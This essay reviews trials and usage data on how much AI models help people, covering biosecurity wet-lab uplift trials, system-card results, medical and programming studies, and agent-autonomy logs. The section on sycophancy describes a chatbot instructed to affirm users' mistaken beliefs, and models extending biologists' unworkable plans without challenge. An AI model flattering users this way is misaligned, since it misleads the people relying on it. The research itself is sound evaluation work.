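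Some people made little use of the models. Over the eight weeks, the text each person generated with them ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The average was 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers could count only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models. They could not export image files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens.

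People who used the models more did not do detectably better. The researchers could check this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73), and the same increase in uploaded images went with 0.95 times the odds (interval 0.59 to 1.52). But people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of success, a statistically significant result.

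Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that more use of a model simply produces better results. We can infer much less from it about whether *better* use would help. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help. A person can also generate a lot of text by repeatedly asking the same bad question.

All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the trial, with exercises on prompting and on spotting invented answers. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests that many were still slow to learn how to get the most from the models. He adds that other people might need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial may therefore understate what practised users could do, and Hong and colleagues say it may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate.

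The models also gave a lot of bad advice. The transcripts contained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but on cloning, where the researchers had expected the models to help most, they often recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested supplies sooner than the internet group did, but obtained the right ones at a similar rate. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

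Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Failures in manual work are harder to see in a transcript. Much of the debate about them concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. A written recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it is smooth, but a beginner may not recognise smooth dough. In cell culture, tacit knowledge includes knowing how to work without contaminating anything and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do something.

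Many people have taken comfort in novices' lack of hands-on laboratory skills, because a model that only produces text might never be able to pass them on. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, argues that relying on inexperience for protection is a mistake. An article in Hindustan Times puts more weight on the difficulty of working out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. It says nobody can learn this from a textbook alone, but adds that models are helping with it.

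The trial partly supports both views. Cell culture is reputed to require tacit knowledge, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet. Most of them failed at the other two core tasks, and at first poor manual skill seemed to be the main cause.

### Recounting the failures at cloning

Before starting the physical work of cloning, participants had to use a computer to select the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested supplies, and Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so 44 people seemed to have known what to use but failed in the laboratory.

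*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND that undermines this account. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The analysts read the participants' laboratory notebooks and found that many had then used the wrong pieces.

The analysts recounted based on what each person used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 people had chosen the wrong pieces, including the four already recorded as wrong in the original count. Another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

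| People with models | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested supplies | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The 12 successes are the same in both columns, but the recount moves many of the failures to an earlier step. Of the 65 people who did not complete the task, the original count put 44 at the hands-on step and four at the choice of materials and method. In the recount, 17 failed at the hands-on step and 31 made an unworkable choice. In both counts, the other 17 never requested supplies.

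This suggests that manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, though not a trivial one, since more than half of the people with a workable choice still failed. It also makes the models look worse, because choosing materials was a task suited to a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues selected it for study because they expected a model with enough information to get it right, but they report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

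Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because people who made the wrong choice might have failed at the bench anyway. Those people may also have been less able on average than the people who chose correctly, so giving them the right answer might have produced fewer successes than 41% implies.

Counting only the last attempt could also exaggerate the role of bad choices. Suppose somebody chose the right materials, made a mistake in the laboratory, and then switched to the wrong materials because they blamed their first choice. The recount would record that person as having chosen wrongly, although poor technique caused the original failure.

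We also can't tell from the recount how much of the missing uplift is due to bad advice. Uplift depends on the comparison with the internet group, and 14 of those 76 people completed the task without any advice from a model. We would need the same recount for them, since the original method could have missed wrong choices in their notebooks too.

As a rough estimate, about 13 more people would have completed cloning if the 31 with an unworkable choice had received the right answer and then succeeded at the 41% rate. That would have raised the model group's success rate from 16% to about 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. If they had succeeded at half the 41% rate, the model group would have reached about 24%.

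The effect on the trial's main result would probably have been small. Only a third of the people who completed cloning with a model also completed the other two core tasks. If the same proportion held for 25 people, about eight would have completed all three, or a little over 10% of the group. A trial of this size would usually fail to distinguish that from 6.6%.

Weak models and poor prompting are overlapping explanations for the novices' poor results. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of mid-2025 coped much less well with poor prompts than 2026 models do. A novice who leaves out important information can get a wrong answer from an older model and a right one from a newer model. Whether to blame the novice or the older model is partly a matter of taste, but a better model could fix the problem even if novices learn nothing about prompting.

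### A small trial at Los Alamos

One other team has published a randomized comparison in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten colleagues who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which normally took three days.

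On the first attempt, three of the five people in the model group completed all three days, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the model group and three in the internet group. The researchers found the protein in three samples from the model group and two from the internet group.

The model group's lead on the first attempt is what one would hope for from a useful model, but with only ten people it is very weak evidence. If four of the ten would have succeeded regardless, a random split would put at least three of those four in the model group about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, and sometimes suggested how to write another prompt, so the results partly reflect expert help. They describe the study as a pilot and do not claim to have established uplift.

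In early sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Most volunteers found it distracting and went back to text, even though it seemed well suited to people wearing gloves. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only o1 seemed to solve that problem, but volunteers complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

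The pilot paper recommends dividing future experiments into independent segments, so that a person who fails one part can still attempt the next. If the researchers in the Active Site trial had given everyone the correct materials after the selection step, they could have measured manual skill in all 77 people with models, and nobody would have had to reconstruct it from notebooks a year later.

They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, since a task that is easy for the control group leaves no room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows the opposite danger. When hardly anyone in either group can finish, researchers also learn little about the difference between the groups. Tasks that perhaps a fifth of the control group can complete would probably be more useful, and independent segments would make such tasks easier to find.

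I part company with the pilot's authors over their suggestion that formal tests of statistical significance make no sense for uplift studies.

Observing a person closely can show why they failed, but only a comparison of many people can show whether a model made failure less common.

### Newer models

The models in both trials are now well behind the best available. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the cloning task, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. That expectation is reasonable for the steps people do at a computer, but novices need more than better advice. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed how often people fail to act on a correct suggestion.

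The forecasters were less optimistic about the effect of newer models. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of a model group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests. These forecasters also hadn't seen the recount, which might have persuaded some of them that a better model could remove a large obstacle.

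No wet-lab trial that gave novices 2026 models appears to have been published. Money is one reason, and time is another. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench test, but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and they launched four new leading models while the trial was running.

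METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, and using the results to check what the quicker written tests mean. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy. The delay would still matter for a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a later trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

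## Whether expertise or training closes the gap

Most people in the trials so far were new to the subject, and few had much practice at getting good work out of a model. They might have done better with more knowledge of biology or medicine, more experience with chatbots, or training in how to use them. An employer can hire specialists, wait for staff to gain experience, or send them on a course, but it needs to know which of these works.

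### Biologists and written protocols

OpenAI compared experts and students on the same tasks in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders marked the written answers out of ten. For accuracy, the biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, while the students gained only 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. These effects were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that experts gained more. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

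Developers have published few trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan, and some of them could use a version of Claude without its safeguards.

Anthropic has also tested biologists with doctorates by having them write a detailed virology protocol. It publishes the results in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. The table uses figures from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. Dividing each score by the reported ratio gives the approximate score of the biologists who had only the internet.

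| Model | Score with the model | Score with internet only | Ratio | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | about 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | about 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | about 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

A critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the whole procedure, so even a protocol with the best of these averages would not work. The ratio hardly changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the gain in score grew by about half, from 0.22 to 0.33. The biologists in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, which also helped the control group and so kept the ratio down.

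Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, with ten people using the model and eleven in the control group. One or two different participants could easily have pushed the ratio above 2.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, adds a comparison with the model working alone. Twelve biologists who used it averaged 4.3 critical failures. In five runs with tools and no person involved, the model averaged 4.0. The typical biologist with a doctorate therefore added nothing to what the model could do alone, though the best one made only two critical failures and the best run made three. (Twelve people also have more chances than five runs to produce an unusually good result.)

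These biologists had no background in weapons or biodefence. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the model. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Several independently concluded that it helped most in the areas the user knew least about. One warned that this impression might partly arise because it is difficult to spot errors outside one's own field.

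Another Anthropic trial gives good reason to take that warning seriously. Ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to write plans, and graders found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The graders also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists, by contrast, consistently produced plans that were largely feasible. A model can help beginners more at each step, but specialists can still get further with it because they start with more knowledge and can tell which suggestions to reject.

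Anthropic has since become more concerned about how much its models could help experts. It wrote in its card for Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model did not meet its threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that a similar judgement about the next version rested mostly on the model's failures in strategy, ideas and technical guidance when experts and non-experts tested it.

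### Students who outscored the model

Subject knowledge seems to have helped the medical students in the rheumatology trial. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that the 34 students who used ChatGPT-4o scored 77.5%, more than double the control group's score. They also did slightly better than the model alone, which scored 71.6%. That is rare in trials of this kind.

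There were only three cases, and nearly all of the model's errors were in the one about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model gave that diagnosis in only 6 of 34 conversations and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. The totals imply that it was right in 67 of the 68 conversations about the other two cases.

Before they saw the model's answer, 25 of the 34 students had correctly diagnosed the woman. Afterwards only 18 had, and the number who chose the juvenile disease had risen from one to 13. But two students asked the model about the age limit for that disease and kept their original answer, a kind of challenge people can make only if they know that age matters.

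If the students had kept their own answers for the young woman and copied the model's on the other two cases, they would have been right about 90% of the time. Their actual score shows some useful judgement, because they rejected enough of the bad advice to beat the model overall. It also shows how much the advice lowered their accuracy on a case most of them already understood.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from medical knowledge. Staff gave every student a standard prompt, required them to enter the full case, and asked them to redo it if they left something out. Incomplete descriptions were a major cause of failure in the trial of medical advice for the public. The students with the model had also already attempted each case without it, so they had a second look that the control group lacked. The researchers think the prompt and the complete case details probably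 contributed to the good results, and they accept that results could be worse in ordinary practice, where people write their own prompts.

A fairer test of subject knowledge would give the same prompt and complete cases to people with no medical education. They could probably copy the right answer in two of the cases, but few would have reason to doubt the wrong answer in the third.

### Learning to use the tool

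People can learn a lot about a model by using it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked nearly 1,900 people to recreate a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which they had. The people using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target picture.

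To find out why the groups differed, the researchers ran each group's prompts through the other model. About half of the difference came from the newer model producing better pictures from prompts written for the older one. The other half came from how people changed their prompts while working with the newer model. Testing a new model only with prompts written for an older one would miss the improvement that comes from those changes.

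A third group used DALL-E 3 with a language model that automatically rewrote their prompts. The rewriting removed more than half of DALL-E 3's advantage over the older model, presumably because it often changed what people had asked for. Software that writes prompts for users can therefore make their results worse.

People in this experiment could compare their picture with the target after every attempt. Someone asking for a diagnosis may not find out for weeks, or ever, whether the answer was right, so they have much less chance to learn which prompts work.

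Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that doctors had trouble using a model well without training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had prepared, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4. Despite their medical expertise, the doctors who had GPT-4 achieved only about an eighth of that improvement.

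Later trials with doctors have had mixed results. The rheumatology paper describes a trial by McDuff and colleagues in which a specialised medical model made clinicians more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate than the clinicians using it. In a trial by Liu and colleagues, also described there, lung specialists did not outperform a medical model even with its help, but doctors with intermediate experience in endocrinology did. Seniority alone doesn't determine who works well with a model.

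Formal training might do more. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan about 20 hours of instruction in using language models, then randomly assigned them to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4o. The doctors with the model scored about 71%, and those without it 43%. The model alone scored roughly 11 points higher than the doctors who used it. Access to the model therefore closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone, far more than in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

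Doctors in both groups had taken the course, and no group of untrained doctors had the model, so the trial did not measure how much the course contributed. Comparing it with the earlier trial does not isolate the course's effect either. The two trials used different models, and doctors without a model scored 43% in Pakistan against 74% in the earlier trial, so those in Pakistan had much more room to improve. Everyone in the Active Site laboratory trial also took a course, so that trial cannot separate the effect of training either.

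Qazi and colleagues also tested whether doctors trained in AI could catch a model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), some doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The training had covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. It may have prevented some mistakes, but the doctors still made a substantial number.

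To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to give all participants the same model and teach only half of them how to use it. Such a study would cost much less than a wet-lab trial, but published examples with professionals are hard to find.

### Experienced programmers

Experts can also misjudge whether a model helps them. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects, most of which they had contributed to for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards the programmers still believed the tools had cut their time by 20%.

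The programmers in the trial knew their own code extremely well, so a model could add less to what they knew. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and correcting it. Many had used chatbots before but were new to the trial's main AI code editor. Few had long experience with the editor, so the trial can't separate the effect of too little practice with it from the effect of knowing the code so well.

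In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. This time some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and others held back tasks they particularly wanted to use it for. METR thinks the real time saving was probably larger than its estimates. I think there has likely been a change since 2025, but its size is unknown.

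The first trial is a good reason to distrust surveys of productivity. The system card for Opus 4.5 reports a survey of 18 members of Anthropic's technical staff, mostly heavy users of its programming tool Claude Code. Their median estimate was that the model had improved their productivity by 100%, and the mean was 220%, so a few people must have given very high figures. These estimates may be roughly right, as the staff had a better model and far more practice than most of METR's programmers. But the programmers in METR's trial were also sincere, and they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

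Most of the Anthropic staff said they would rather lose the new model than lose Claude Code. They thought the scaffold contributed more to their productivity than the model did. If they are right, an employer who gives staff a better model in a plain chat window may see less improvement than expected.

### Advice that arrives without a prompt

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a model built into the medical records at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians did not need to prompt the model, because it read their notes as they typed and offered advice automatically. They were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior doctor to consult. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them the model and left 51 without it, then followed 9,691 patients.

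Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was higher with the model but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because patients were divided unevenly between the two groups at some clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the model group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

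The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, although a failure rate of about 2% could not have fallen far in absolute terms.

The clinicians' notes did improve. In 2,000 consultations, the odds that reviewers found an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 1.74 times as high with the model, and the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Better notes might reflect better care, or clinicians might have used the advice to write a more complete record of what they would have done anyway. The trial found no significant difference in antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure.

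Clinicians also left much of the model's advice unused. The researchers reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts, which appeared when the model flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of these alerts. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

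The experts may have been too harsh, because a clinician who sees the patient can know things that aren't in the notes. A patient may also be unable to afford a test that the model recommends. Even so, Agweyu and colleagues show that a health service can eliminate bad prompts and still lose much of the benefit when staff have to decide what to do with the advice. They added no incentives to follow the advice, to see what would happen in routine care.

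### When the model agrees too readily

Some of the shortfall comes from the model. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tells novices that their mistaken ideas are right, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

Researchers asked 24 students who knew some machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student used a flattering chatbot on one program and a less flattering chatbot on the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. The only difference was that the researchers had instructed the flattering one to support the user's beliefs.

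Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less flattering chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one, a result indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant.

The two chatbots scored almost the same on multiple-choice computer science questions, with 82% and 80% on college questions and 95% and 96% on high-school ones. A developer who saw only these scores, from tests without users, would have no reason to expect one of the chatbots to be nearly useless to a beginner.

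The students expressed mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to about the same extent, but the flattering one led them to pursue their mistakes further. One student asked the flattering chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several rounds trying to make that code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said.

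Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the flattery. Some blamed their own prompts for the difference between the chatbots. The students rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable, so a company that relied on user ratings could easily choose the worse one.

Judging by quizzes before and after each task, flattery did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often. But these students were no better at noticing the flattery, and the study had so few students that the result needs repeating.

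The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of flattery in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their own theories because the two chatbots behaved much alike when someone just asked what was wrong. A separate model with the solutions also told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were mistaken. The less flattering chatbot was therefore better informed than a normal one, and the flattering one agreed with ideas it had been told were wrong. Still, the students' mistakes were ordinary, and the graders in Anthropic's trial saw biologists with doctorates receive similar encouragement for ideas that couldn't work.

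### Which remedies have evidence

Giving a model all the relevant facts is probably the best-supported way to help users. The rheumatology students did well when staff made sure they did this, and members of the public often did badly when nobody checked. But no trial in this group randomly varied that step alone, and the students and the public differed in many other ways. A hospital could do much the same by connecting the model to its records, as the Kenyan clinics did, but it would also have to deal with staff who ignore good advice.

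Only one small experiment supports making a chatbot less flattering, but its evidence is unusually direct because the researchers changed only the instruction about flattery. This change also requires no effort from users. Some of the students already asked chatbots in everyday life for alternatives or for the weaknesses of an idea. That seems sensible, but the experiment did not test whether it works.

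Training is promising but largely untested. The doctors in Pakistan benefited greatly from GPT-4o after their course, but nobody knows how much they would have benefited without the training. I still expect a short course to be worth its cost in most workplaces, especially if people practise on cases where the model is wrong and find out immediately whether they caught the mistake.

Subject knowledge helps mainly when a model makes a mistake that the user can recognise. It did little for the doctors with GPT-4, who could have gained a lot by accepting more of the model's answers, and it left METR's programmers with little to gain from AI. A doctorate in biology also did not help the average user of Mythos Preview beat the model working alone.

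## What usage records show

In the trials, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew the right answers. AI companies' logs are a better guide to ordinary use because they cover millions of people working on their own tasks. But most of those tasks have no answer key, and the users were not randomly assigned to models.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cited usage records to argue that customers get much less from AI models than they could. OpenAI calls the difference between what the tools can do and what a typical user does with them a *capability overhang*. This seems to be the gap between potential and realized capability, though neither company measured that gap directly.

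### Seven times the reasoning

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and the number of tokens they use for this is a rough measure of effort. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared this number across monthly users of the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Per message, the ratio was almost three. If both ratios describe the same people, the heavy users also sent a little over twice as many messages.

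This measure compares customers with each other. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure the true ceiling of the tools. The top 5% would be well ahead of the median in almost any record of use. A taxi driver covers many times the distance of a typical car owner, but that doesn't mean the owner should drive more, and the gap between customers likewise doesn't mean the typical customer should use the tools more.

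Token counts also measure effort, not results. Extra reasoning often improves an answer, so testers may raise a model's computing budget to get its best score, but a model can also reason at length about a badly worded question. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that frontier users consume "seven times the amount of intelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI has claimed that these users can produce more economically valuable work as a result, but token counts don't measure the value of their work. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* similarly criticizes OpenAI for equating the use of reasoning with productivity.

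The best support for OpenAI's claim is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. These reports may be wrong, since programmers in METR's study also reported saving time when they had lost it. The correlation may also arise because people whose jobs suit the model both use more features and save more time.

OpenAI argues that the sevenfold gap is an underestimate, because its average employee uses 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus user. But people who build language models have unusual needs. OpenAI also seems to be comparing a mean with a median, and a few very heavy users can greatly raise a mean.

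A country's average use depends heavily on who subscribes. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning per Plus user, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI points out that the $20 price of Plus is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be heavier users than the average resident.

### Choosing a model and a setting

OpenAI found that among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 14% had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search. These figures are more direct evidence of unused capability than the sevenfold ratio, although an employee who only wants help polishing emails may be missing very little.

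Anthropic's customers can choose between Opus, its most capable class of models, and cheaper ones such as Sonnet. For its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations and other records from a week in February, when Sonnet was the default. Paying users of the Claude website chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that people earn for a kind of task, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points, and by 2.8 points among customers whose own software calls the model. People therefore seem to save the stronger model for harder work, though not very strictly. A student who looks up a definition with Sonnet probably loses nothing.

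In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for general office work. Many users in the other 90% of conversations probably had free accounts, which may not have offered Opus, so we can't conclude that they chose poorly. Use of extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer, hardly varied with the value of the work. People switched it on in 34% of conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations and 31% of those from the worst-paid third.

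The product can matter as much as the model. A model rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude had decided for itself in each conversation, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, the difference in average rating was still 0.26 points. However, someone who opens a programming agent to write a blog post is probably already comfortable with delegating.

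### How long people let agents run

An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files or running code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, a coding agent, from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If turns that long were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would include one.

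For comparison, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

Anthropic accepts that the 45-second and five-hour figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, and the agent might do the same job in 20 minutes. METR's tests also had no user to interrupt the work and no real consequences if it went wrong. Faster models shorten runs too. Anthropic offers a mode of Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute run to as little as 18 minutes even if the user delegated the same work.

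Anthropic also notes that the longest runs grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model. It suggests that part of the growth came from users learning to trust the agent and from improvements to the product. That is plausible, but growth could also look smooth if users took weeks to discover what a new model can do. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, so later figures cover a rather different group.

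Turns that look the same in a log of turn lengths can be short for different reasons. One programmer only needs the agent to rename a variable, which takes it 45 seconds. Another gave it a day's work last week, couldn't get a usable result, and now hands over only small pieces. A third is changing a payment system and checks every edit before allowing the next, giving up some speed to avoid an expensive mistake.

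Anthropic also used Claude to classify 500,000 user interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude also stops by itself, most often to let the user choose between approaches, which shortens the turn even if the user would have let it continue.

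People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns this off.

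The most experienced users in that analysis were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Many may have intended from the start to delegate a great deal.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A company could encourage a random group of users to hand over larger tasks, then check a month later how much of the resulting work was still in use. If those users got more done without more mistakes, they had been delegating too little out of habit or caution. If their work got worse, the close supervision was probably justified.

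Researchers could also take jobs that people had split into small pieces and, with permission, give each whole job to the same agent. If the agent usually failed, the users had probably judged its limits well, at least for that scaffold. This would test the model alone on tasks people actually have, which standard benchmarks don't do. An even easier method would be to ask a sample of users, just after a short turn, whether they had more work they would have liked to delegate.

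### Whether experienced users succeed more often

In the March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after it also adjusted for factors such as country, model and type of use.

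Experienced users wrote more sophisticated prompts and used Claude more for work and less for personal tasks. Their lead in success rate shrank in comparisons of people doing the same task, so they seem to bring Claude slightly more of the tasks it does well. One might expect the opposite from their prompts and work use, because Anthropic (2026) found in its January Economic Index report that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Some experienced users may have learned what to ask for, which would itself be a useful skill.

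Experienced users' higher success rate doesn't prove that people improve with practice. Suppose half of all new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 65%. If four fifths of the less successful half quit within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining users will average about 68%, roughly 3 points higher, even though nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, but its adjustments can't remove it because the sample didn't include people who had stopped using Claude. To measure learning, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up and keep track of those who left.

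Claude also judged from the transcripts which conversations had succeeded. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, a judge who read only the conversations could have counted about twice as many successes as there were, because many participants didn't act on a correct suggestion. Experienced users might be better at acting on a good answer, or they might just thank the model more often, and it is hard to tell which from transcripts alone.

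In a separate study, the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 good habits in 9,830 conversations from one week in January. People built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations, and those conversations contained about twice as many of the other habits as the rest. However, the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, and a longer conversation gives people more chances to show any habit. The study did not measure whether users got what they wanted. Anthropic planned to compare new and experienced users but had not yet done so.

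### Experts and novices in the same tool

Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code used a stricter test of success. For a session to count as a *verified success*, Claude had to judge that the user had achieved their goal and find firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or explicit confirmation from the user. The study covered about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude also rated each user's knowledge of the specific task from novice to expert, so an experienced engineer asking a first question about a new programming language could count as a novice.

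| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
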